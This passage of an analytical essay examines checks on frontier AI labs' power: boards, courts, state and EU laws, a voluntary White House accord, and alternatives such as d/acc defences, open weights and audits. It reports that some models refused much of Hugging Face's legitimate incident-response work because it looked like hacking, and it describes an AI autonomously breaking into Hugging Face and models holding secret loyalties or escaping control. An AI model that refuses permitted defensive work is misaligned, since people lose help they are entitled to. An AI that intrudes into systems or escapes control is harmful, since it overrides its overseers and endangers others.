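If governments ever require products that only a few labs sell, it will matter whether anyone can overrule those labs. The critics' fourth premise is that checks on the labs do not keep up with the labs' power. A check is worth little unless someone independent of the lab can use it and the lab has to obey. The best evidence that a check works is that it has stopped a lab from doing something the lab wanted to do.

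### Boards that can dismiss the chief executive

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has one of the strongest internal checks at any AI lab. It appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt a model's release. But in January 2026 the two boards had nearly the same members, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling their own decisions.

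OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its power to dismiss a chief executive once, on November 17, 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board. A board's right to dismiss a chief executive is weak if the staff can take their knowledge to another company.

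Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees are not known to have blocked a release. This doesn't prove that the trust is weak, since they may have agreed with management each time, but its power hasn't been publicly tested. Meta has no comparable check, since Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

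### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The revolt of 2023 showed that employees can defeat a board, but they did it to bring a chief executive back. Employees can also put pressure on management by choosing where to work. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He writes that those companies then take much more interest in these practices. This gives scarce researchers some influence before a lab hires them, but they have less once they work there and disagree with it.

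On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared the way the company had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

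ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust.

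OpenAI could have had a good reason to dismiss the three employees. Details of how a model broke into another company might help attackers, and most employers would dismiss someone who ignored clear rules about such material. But OpenAI hasn't said what information the three shared, so outsiders can't tell whether they broke the rules or were dismissed in retaliation. METR had already published its report in late August, so the dismissals didn't stop that investigation. They could still weaken the next one, because evaluators learn a lot from employees who speak freely.

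California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain lab employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to their superiors. It doesn't mention private evaluators, and it may not have protected the researchers even if their account is entirely right.

Employees' warnings may also have failed earlier. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a September New York Times report that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months before the break-in.

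### What courts and attorneys general can do

Courts can force a lab to hand over documents, pay damages or change its conduct. But someone has to sue, usually after the harm has happened, and a case can outlast several generations of models. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. If judges agree, labs will have a strong financial reason to contain their models. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it's unclear which laws apply.

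Several state attorneys general and private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users, and courts have yet to decide the states' cases. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California have already made OpenAI change its plans. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices, which supervise charities. That October the two offices let a revised restructuring go ahead, with conditions on safety and governance.

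This is one of the clearest cases of public officials stopping a lab from doing what it wanted. But they had this power because OpenAI began as a charity, and they have no similar power over Meta or SpaceXAI.

### Three binding laws

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier models:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
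| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Much the same as California's |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
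| Can officials withdraw a model? | Yes, from the EU market | No | No |

Anthropic takes in $1 million every few minutes. A fine of 3% of its annual sales, at the November rate, would be about $2.4 billion, which a lab could not treat as a routine expense. California's law may still be useful, because a published safety framework lets employees, journalists and plaintiffs compare a lab's promises with its actions.

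The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little record to judge them by. Even a determined Commission could not stop an American lab from training a model in the United States and using it internally. The researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry most about models that labs use internally.

### The White House Accord

American federal policy is voluntary so far. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They promised to:

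- adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- give the staff responsible enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems;
- have independent auditors assess the models;
- have an independent committee of the board review the company's progress.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, are not among the six.

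The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

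Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that an audit would normally use, and they will set those standards themselves. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote, and can lose the right to practise for doing it badly. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by a working auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly because careless auditors will otherwise undercut careful ones.

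The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan lists audits and severe-risk evaluations as duties, but the institute objected that these depend on other steps the plan doesn't spell out.

People's opinions of the accord depend largely on what they think the alternative is. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed it as a path to self-regulation, though it left some questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the labs as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

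The record of voluntary promises supports Basu's scepticism. In July 2023 the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* already included testing by outside experts before release. More than three years later, the government was still asking labs to hire an auditor. The new deadlines at least let the public see which labs miss them. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a lab if breaking a public promise deceives its customers. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

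The administration also has political ties to one of the companies it is supposed to watch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A check that depends on one administration's goodwill is more vulnerable to favouritism than a law would be, though the donation doesn't prove that any has occurred.

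### Amodei's proposed law

In his November essay, Amodei asked for binding rules that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit evaluators with roughly an employee's access. After finishing a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. The government could also block training that looked too dangerous. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

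The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last. Without a delay, people might not have time to find a dangerous flaw in one generation before it shapes the next.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow a weaker version of the rules Amodei wants in law. It has let in embedded evaluators, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, though the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer. Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

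Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

### Capture or sincerity?

The usual argument for Sacks's charge is that rules cost small companies proportionally more. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its current revenue on it, while a lab with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Amodei's rules are for frontier companies, so a high enough threshold would exempt most small ones. But a growing company would have to start complying just as it became a serious competitor.

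The waiting period, by contrast, could reduce the leading lab's advantage. If only that lab's model is strong enough to trigger the wait, its rivals can keep using their own models for research and catch up somewhat. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose this. However, Amodei also wants to keep the export controls on chips for China, which benefit Anthropic by holding back some of its rivals.

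A lab's sincerity about regulation is easier to judge when the rules that would improve safety differ from those that would benefit the company, since neither its enthusiasm for regulation nor its profits can show whether it is sincere. A sincere lab should support a stricter bill that someone else wrote, accept exemptions for smaller competitors, and ask for the same things in private as in public. It should also keep its own burdensome rules when a rival gains from ignoring them. A lab seeking regulatory capture would insist on the parts of a bill that burden others and negotiate to remove the parts that restrict itself.

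In October Politico obtained a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, which made it possible to compare the company's private requests with its public ones. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would have allowed labs to pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and would have overridden some state laws.

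Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Like Hashim, Sacks suspects Anthropic of serving its own interests, but he thinks its rules would be too strict.

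Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put ideas the company had published months earlier into legal language and left out others that were too new. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

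The leaked draft is better evidence for Hashim's charge than for Sacks's. Evaluators whom a lab chooses and pays have a reason to please it even if no single payment depends on the result, because the lab can hire someone else next year. Still, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's existing law, and a company may ask for less than it wants because it thinks Congress won't pass anything stronger. The November proposal was tougher, but Amodei published it after the backlash, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would have accepted without the leak.

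The six-week training delay looks like stronger evidence of sincerity, because time is valuable in this industry. But Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so nobody can cite a fall in the company's value as proof of sacrifice. The delay may still have hurt the company, since share prices move for many reasons.

Timothy Noah, writing in the New Republic, favours regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*). This seems sensible whichever view of Anthropic is right, because legislators can use a lab's knowledge of its models without adopting the regulation it drafts.

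### A lawsuit over slowing down

Labs could agree to slow down together without a new law, but such an agreement might be illegal. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, the Associated Press reported, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

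Antitrust law treats an agreement between rivals to hold back a product much like an agreement to raise its price, since customers get less for their money either way. To win, the subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Similar statements by several chief executives are not enough by themselves. Companies are allowed to jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition.

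A private pact among labs to slow down would be riskier, even with good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's rule that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A lab that signed such a pact might have to make a very similar argument.

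The subscribers' suit gives the labs a reason, or an excuse, to refuse the joint pacing framework that state legislators urged them to adopt in September. Antitrust law is one of the few checks on corporate power that already carry strong penalties, and here it discourages companies from restraining themselves. Government approval would reduce the legal risk, but the government would then help decide how fast the labs may go.

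### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that would be a mistake. He fears that a government would use safety laws to command the labs, because terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are vague enough to mean whatever officials want. Officials could call a model manipulative if it criticizes the president's tariffs, a threat to national security if it refuses to help with mass surveillance, or an "autonomy risk" if it has its own sense of right and wrong.

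Patel supports this with the Pentagon's supply-chain case against Anthropic, in which officials used a law meant to keep Huawei's components out of military hardware. He argues that if officials can stretch a law unrelated to AI, they could do much more with one written for it. He would instead ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and outlaw government abuses such as AI-powered surveillance. He compares AI to industrialization, which also produced terrible weapons but didn't lead free societies to put every factory under state control.

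Patel's proposal to ban harmful uses leaves a gap, because such a ban works best on people who fear punishment, and Amodei's proposal is partly about models that act without anyone's permission. Cyberattacks are already illegal, and that didn't stop OpenAI's models from getting into Hugging Face. Patel accepts that some regulation is probably inevitable and that it could help labs that can't be careful unless their competitors are too, but he says he doesn't know how to design it safely.

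His argument also makes the leaked draft look better. Anyone who fears political abuse should want its narrow conditions for blocking a model, though safety advocates disliked them. An official who had to show an imminent risk to 50 lives would find it hard to ban a model for criticizing tariffs.

### Can splitting the power help?

A government strong enough to stop a lab may also be strong enough to use it for its own purposes. The fastest check on a lab in 2026 was the June export restriction on Anthropic's models. It ended in a negotiation with the administration, and no court decided whether the order was justified.

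Governments may also be too dependent on the labs to regulate them well. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarizes an article by Emanuele Rossi, who argues that states keep their legal authority but rely on technology they often neither develop nor own. At the G7 summit in June, Altman held separate meetings with heads of government, much as a visiting statesman would. A government that needs a lab's models for its defence may hesitate to shut the lab down, and may prefer to keep it powerful and obedient.

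Some checks on the labs add almost nothing to state power. If a law makes a lab publish its risk assessments, the government learns no more than the public does. Lawsuits for damages let injured people act without an official's approval, and whistleblower protection helps employees whether the wrongdoer is their company or an agency it works for. The power to block training or withdraw a model adds much more to state power. Embedded evaluators fall in between, because the government could also use their access to gather intelligence if they reported to it alone. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that set the accord's deadlines.

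The obvious remedy for the most dangerous powers is to divide them. Congress could define the harms that justify blocking a model, independent auditors could establish the facts, an agency could request an order, and a judge could decide whether to grant it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president could get each of three bodies to approve an abusive order one time in five. If all three had to agree and decided independently, the order would succeed less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if each body approved a justified order nine times in ten, all three would approve it only 73% of the time.

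Dividing the power makes it much harder to abuse but also makes protection somewhat less reliable. That is probably a good trade for a power as broad as blocking a training run, but a poor one if a model has already escaped and is breaking into hospital computers. Many legal systems let an official act at once in an emergency but require a judge to confirm the order within days. If such a rule had applied in June, the administration would have had to defend its restriction in court while the models were still offline.

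The protection is also weaker if the bodies aren't really independent. One president can appoint the head of the agency and many of the judges, and labs may pay the auditors. In the Pentagon dispute, one court blocked the government's broadest measures against Anthropic, but another upheld a narrower one.

Congress would have to create any such system, and in September it was deadlocked. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes, but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and could veto it. If he signed a law that let an agency block models, his own appointees would be the first to use that power.

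## Can society be protected without concentrating power?

Even if several bodies share the power to block a dangerous model, very few people hold that power. Some philosophers think society may have to accept far more concentration than that, because if a technology let anyone cause a catastrophe, there might be no other way to prevent one. If they are right, critics of the labs can still dispute who should control access to AI, but they have to accept that someone should.

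### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings), and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

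Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could ban the research, but others would rediscover the method, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass. Extortionists, fanatics and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

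The argument has three premises:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will eventually give individuals or small groups the means to devastate civilization. Bostrom sets the bar at an event as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.
2. Some people would use those means even at great cost to themselves.
3. States can't watch people closely enough to stop all of them, and no world authority can make every state try.

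It follows that devastation would be extremely likely unless states became far better at policing and some form of global governance became far stronger.

Moderate improvements in policing or mental health care would hardly help. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than about 8,000 people worldwide, would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment. Suppose we know only that it would take between one and a million attackers to devastate civilization, and treat each factor of ten in that range as equally likely. The chance that 8,000 are enough is about 65% (log₁₀ 8,000 ÷ 6). If better policing or mental health care halved the number of attackers, the chance would fall only to about 60%.

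So prevention would have to be nearly perfect. In the scenario Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. If the system cost $140 per person per year, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1% of world output. Governments would have to build it before the danger appeared, because construction would take years and they might have only days of warning. They could leave it mostly switched off until then, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever gained control of the system could turn it on.

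Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. His paper gives a reason for more surveillance, but he deliberately leaves out most of the case against it. Readers still have to weigh that reason against everything else they know about police states.

### Is the cure another black ball?

We could be living in what Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls a friendly world, where such a technology is extremely unlikely ever to appear. Our safe history so far is weak evidence that we are. Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would have no reason to fear one until they had learned enough chemistry to start a blaze that consumed everything. The example doesn't show how likely a black ball is on Earth.

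The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that dangerous technologies usually have antidotes. Against bioterrorism, these could be cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. If an antidote would otherwise arrive ten years after the danger, doubling the pace of all research would cut the wait to five years. This argument works only if every danger has an antidote, and Bostrom raises the possibility that some dangers would permanently favor destruction over defense. Faster research would also shorten only the research stage. Scientists with better tools could design a vaccine in days, but nurses would still have to inject it into billions of people.

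The essay's other objection, that a world government with total surveillance would itself be dangerous, is stronger. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people. A world government with total surveillance would have to crush dissent to survive, and it would want the most dangerous weapons and AI for itself. If the wrong people captured it, nobody outside could correct them. Bostrom grants that this "could be game over for political progress", and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates. Zero-knowledge proofs might help to hide everything officials don't need to see. But a world government strong enough to enforce those limits could also remove them.

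The hypothesis gives the labs little support in any case. Under the hypothesis, protection requires states that can stop nearly every attacker, whereas gated release keeps a capability from the public for about half a year. A company that screens its own customers also doesn't stop people who use someone else's model.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

A milder argument for concentration is that having fewer companies build AI could reduce some risks. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would have no rivals to race, and so less reason to skimp on safety. Fewer people could misuse the most dangerous capabilities if only one organization had them. Great powers could not go to war if one country held all the power.

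80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and technical progress could reduce the same risks without a monopoly. It also argues that competing to become the monopolist could make companies and governments more reckless, because whoever came second would lose everything. Its third reply is that several measures against concentration also make AI safer. For example, an audit for tampering can catch both a scheming executive and a model with aims of its own. 80,000 Hours concludes that the overall effect of concentration on other AI risks is unclear.

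The second reply seems the most important for 2026. There is already more than one developer, and a government that announced it would license only one lab would give all the others a reason to rush. Merging the leading labs might avoid that rush, but it would remove the rivals who now test one another's claims and hire one another's dissenters.

### Defences that watch nobody

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge. He calls this d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Each part of the name answers a danger he describes in *d/acc* (2025). If people spread technology widely but neglect defence, they risk either a catastrophe or someone "positioning themselves as a protector" and staying in power permanently, which is close to what critics accuse the labs of. If they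 build defences under central control, whoever controls them may cause harm. If they try to stop technology altogether, those who break the rules gain an advantage.

Air filtration is a good example because filters would work against a virus nobody had seen before and would collect no information about anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person infected with a new virus passes it to three others. If filters in buildings stopped half of all transmission, that number would fall to 1.5. If some people wearing masks or staying at home when a test detected the virus stopped 40% of the remaining transmission, it would fall to 0.9. Each round of infections would then be smaller than the last, and the outbreak would die out.

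Building owners and public health agencies would run such defences, and software makers and network operators would run the equivalent for computers. The Stimson Center calls for faster patching and suggests detecting intruders by their unusual behaviour, which could catch an attack through a flaw nobody knew about. Detecting intruders this way requires a company to monitor its own network, and therefore its staff, but not the public.

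Nobody has enough reason to pay for these defences. A landlord who installs air filters bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the tenants would have infected elsewhere. Nielsen points out that markets undersupply protection for this reason and considers taxing AI companies for the harm they cause to others. Philanthropy fills some of the gap. For example, indoor air cleaning is a priority of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme.

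The other weakness is time. The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that AI might match humans within three years and far surpass them three years later, while society would need decades to build all these defences. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. This is a fair answer to a forecast in which AI can build almost anything, but it doesn't help if AI learns to design a virus several years before it can install a filter.

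Buterin proposes a way to slow AI down in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signed permission from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military, to keep running. The bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two by withholding permission. Permission would cover every chip or none, so officials could not exempt a favoured company. But any one of the three bodies could halt AI everywhere, and a country that made its own chips could build them without this control.

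### Open weights and a research commons

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to spread power, because no company can then cut users off or read what they ask. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter published by Nvidia, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It also concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Four of the first 25 signatories, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, had been given privileged access to a closed model as launch partners in Project Glasswing, but they still did not think closed models were enough.

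By early August, 235 companies had signed the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic sells access to models only it can run. OpenAI is harder to predict, since it signed within days of Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which described the two labs as sharing a position. Anthropic didn't sign, though its chief executive called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)).

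With open weights, people can use a frontier model but don't learn how to build the next one. Konwinski's research commons is meant to spread that knowledge. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund frontier-scale computing power, state-of-the-art models and support staff for scientists from many institutions to share. He compares it to the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. A commons would mainly protect against mistakes that a secretive lab fails to notice, and against researchers having to join such a lab to work at the frontier.

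Konwinski admits that the commons would never match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money will push researchers towards methods the labs overlook. Success would raise a harder problem, because a commons that trained a model as dangerous as Mythos would have to decide who could use it, and would then be a gatekeeper too. It would be a better gatekeeper than a private lab if scientists and the public chose its managers and could read the reasons for its decisions, but the companies that supplied the chips and models would still have some influence over it.

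### Checks on insiders

Some protections guard against the people who run AI rather than the people who use it. When a capability is too dangerous for everyone to have, 80,000 Hours proposes sharing it with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, so that no organization is far ahead of the rest. Courts could use models with that capability to check a lab's technical evidence.

If each of these bodies has its own copy of the weights, there are more copies to steal. With 20 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). If they use the lab's computers instead, the lab can see what its overseers are asking and can cut off their access. An independent data centre with a few copies, run by neither the lab nor the president, would be a reasonable compromise. Under any of these arrangements, a legislature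 would also need staff who understand the answers.

Auditors can also check models for secret loyalties. Tests from outside miss most of them, so auditors need the training data and a record of who changed what. 80,000 Hours also proposes tighter security inside labs, which would make it harder for an executive to tamper with a model unnoticed. For example, a lab could require two people from different teams to approve any change to training. This works only while both teams have enough people, and AI may replace many of them.

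Labs could also train AI to obey the law, so that a model would refuse an order to help with a coup, as a soldier might. This needs no surveillance, and the model would refuse presidents and chief executives alike. It fails where the law permits too much, as with location data that US agencies consider themselves free to buy. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the laws the model obeys. A lab might tell the model to put constitutional limits above ordinary statutes and orders, but then the lab would decide how the constitution applies in a crisis.

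80,000 Hours acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the problem these measures would solve. In September 2025 it knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled concentration of power, and of one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

### Bargaining over data

The measures above don't change who gets the money. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to bargain collectively with AI companies, as a trade union does with an employer. A single newspaper that withholds its archive loses a fee and has little effect on the lab. If most newspapers authorized one organization to negotiate for them, the lab would have to take their terms seriously. Those terms could include payment, reports on how the company uses the material, and limits on what the company may build with it.

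The members would run these organizations, and researchers would help by estimating how much each body of data improves a model. In the United States, the organizations would need protection from antitrust law, which can treat writers who agree on a price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues prefer bargaining to relying on regulation alone, partly because AI labs have political influence. They also doubt that open models are enough, partly because the best closed models may stay ahead.

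Labs have already trained on much of the public internet, so data owners' bargaining power comes mostly from new or private information. A large lab can also afford licence fees that would ruin a newcomer. Unless the organizations selling licences charged small developers less, a scheme meant to spread wealth could protect large labs from competition.

### A pathogen and a software flaw

Suppose a new model could guide someone with modest training through designing a virus that causes a pandemic. Suppose another could find serious flaws in most software. The alternatives to concentration perform very differently in the two cases:

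| | Model that can help design a pathogen | Model that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, vaccines and patches | Protect against any attacker, but take years to reach everyone | Patches cost almost nothing to copy, though many owners install them late |
| Open weights | Give attackers the capability permanently | Let defenders run the model on their own machines |
| Research commons | Would have to restrict its own model | Could check shared software that nobody pays to check |
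| Access for courts, legislatures and auditors | Lets outsiders verify the danger, but adds places from which it could leak | Lets outsiders verify the danger, and officials can secure their own systems |
| Audits and law-abiding AI | Make misuse by insiders harder, but anyone can retrain open weights | Same strengths and limits |
| Bargaining over data | Might keep unpublished virus research out of training | Has little effect, because so much code is already public |

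Pathogens are hard to defend against mainly because an attacker needs to succeed only once and defenders can't simply copy a fix. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei worries that capable models may quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped Covid vaccines to market. He wants developers to test for this before they release any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. If a lab discovers a dangerous use after release, it can block that use only if it has kept the weights private.

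Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the best case for waiting before banning open weights. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed nobody. AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably come first and frighten governments into acting. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, admits that attacks may be too rare to provide this warning. If somebody attempts one every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling the deaths to multiplying them by a thousand, the chance of an attempt in those two years is about 33% (1 − e^(−2/5)). Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks that hacking would alarm governments anyway. But a ban after the warning would come too late for weights that people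 had already downloaded.

For a model like this, some concentration looks justified, but it can be much narrower than the labs' present control. Approved biologists could use the dangerous functions, and an official body rather than the lab could decide who qualifies. Governments could also control physical steps such as making DNA. Bostrom suggests they could limit this work to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anyone buy a machine to do it. Those suppliers would have to check who was ordering what, but far fewer people order DNA than use chatbots. A purely national rule would leave a gap because determined attackers might find an unmonitored supplier abroad, so filters and vaccines are still needed.

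Software differs because defenders can use the same model as attackers, and one good patch can protect millions of machines. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how overly narrow access can hinder defenders. SC Media reports that the company had to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruding AI. According to Fortune (2026), it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that running the model on its own computers kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, from leaving the company.

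Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the difficulty was real. A lab could solve the problem of refusals by approving defenders in advance, but a company whose passwords had just been stolen would still have to send them to an outside firm during the attack.

Open models help criminals as well as defenders, and a hospital that patches slowly may suffer badly. But people can usually restore computers from backups, whereas deaths in a pandemic are irreversible. For software, it therefore makes sense to give defenders a short head start, followed by wide access and more money for organisations that are slow to patch. For pathogens, society may need to restrict access until the defences are in place, however long that takes. A lab therefore can't justify a permanent limit on security research by citing the risk of bioweapons.

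### Four questions for any protective measure

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular protection concentrates power can ask four things about it:

- Does it collect personal data? An air filter doesn't. A freedom tag collects almost everything.
- Can outsiders inspect it? They should be able to test whether it works and see whom it turns away, without needing the operator's permission.
- Does it expire? A restriction should lapse unless somebody other than its operator renews it.
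- Does its operator profit if the danger lasts? If so, someone else should judge how serious the danger is.

A measure can be worth accepting despite a bad answer to one question. Vaccine makers profit from disease, and most people accept this because regulators check the vaccines and health agencies decide when to buy them. But a good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. OpenAI earns nothing from reporting users to the police, but the reports rely on private conversations, and the company publishes too little for anyone to judge how accurate the reports are.

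Expiry is the easiest of the four to add, and labs leave it out most often. Anthropic could promise, for example, to lift a limit on security work in its public models six months after the UK's AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model could do the same work. A limit on pathogen design should not lapse merely because another developer has been careless, so an independent body could instead review it every year against progress in vaccines and filters. If safety is the only reason for the limit, the company would lose very little by agreeing to either rule.
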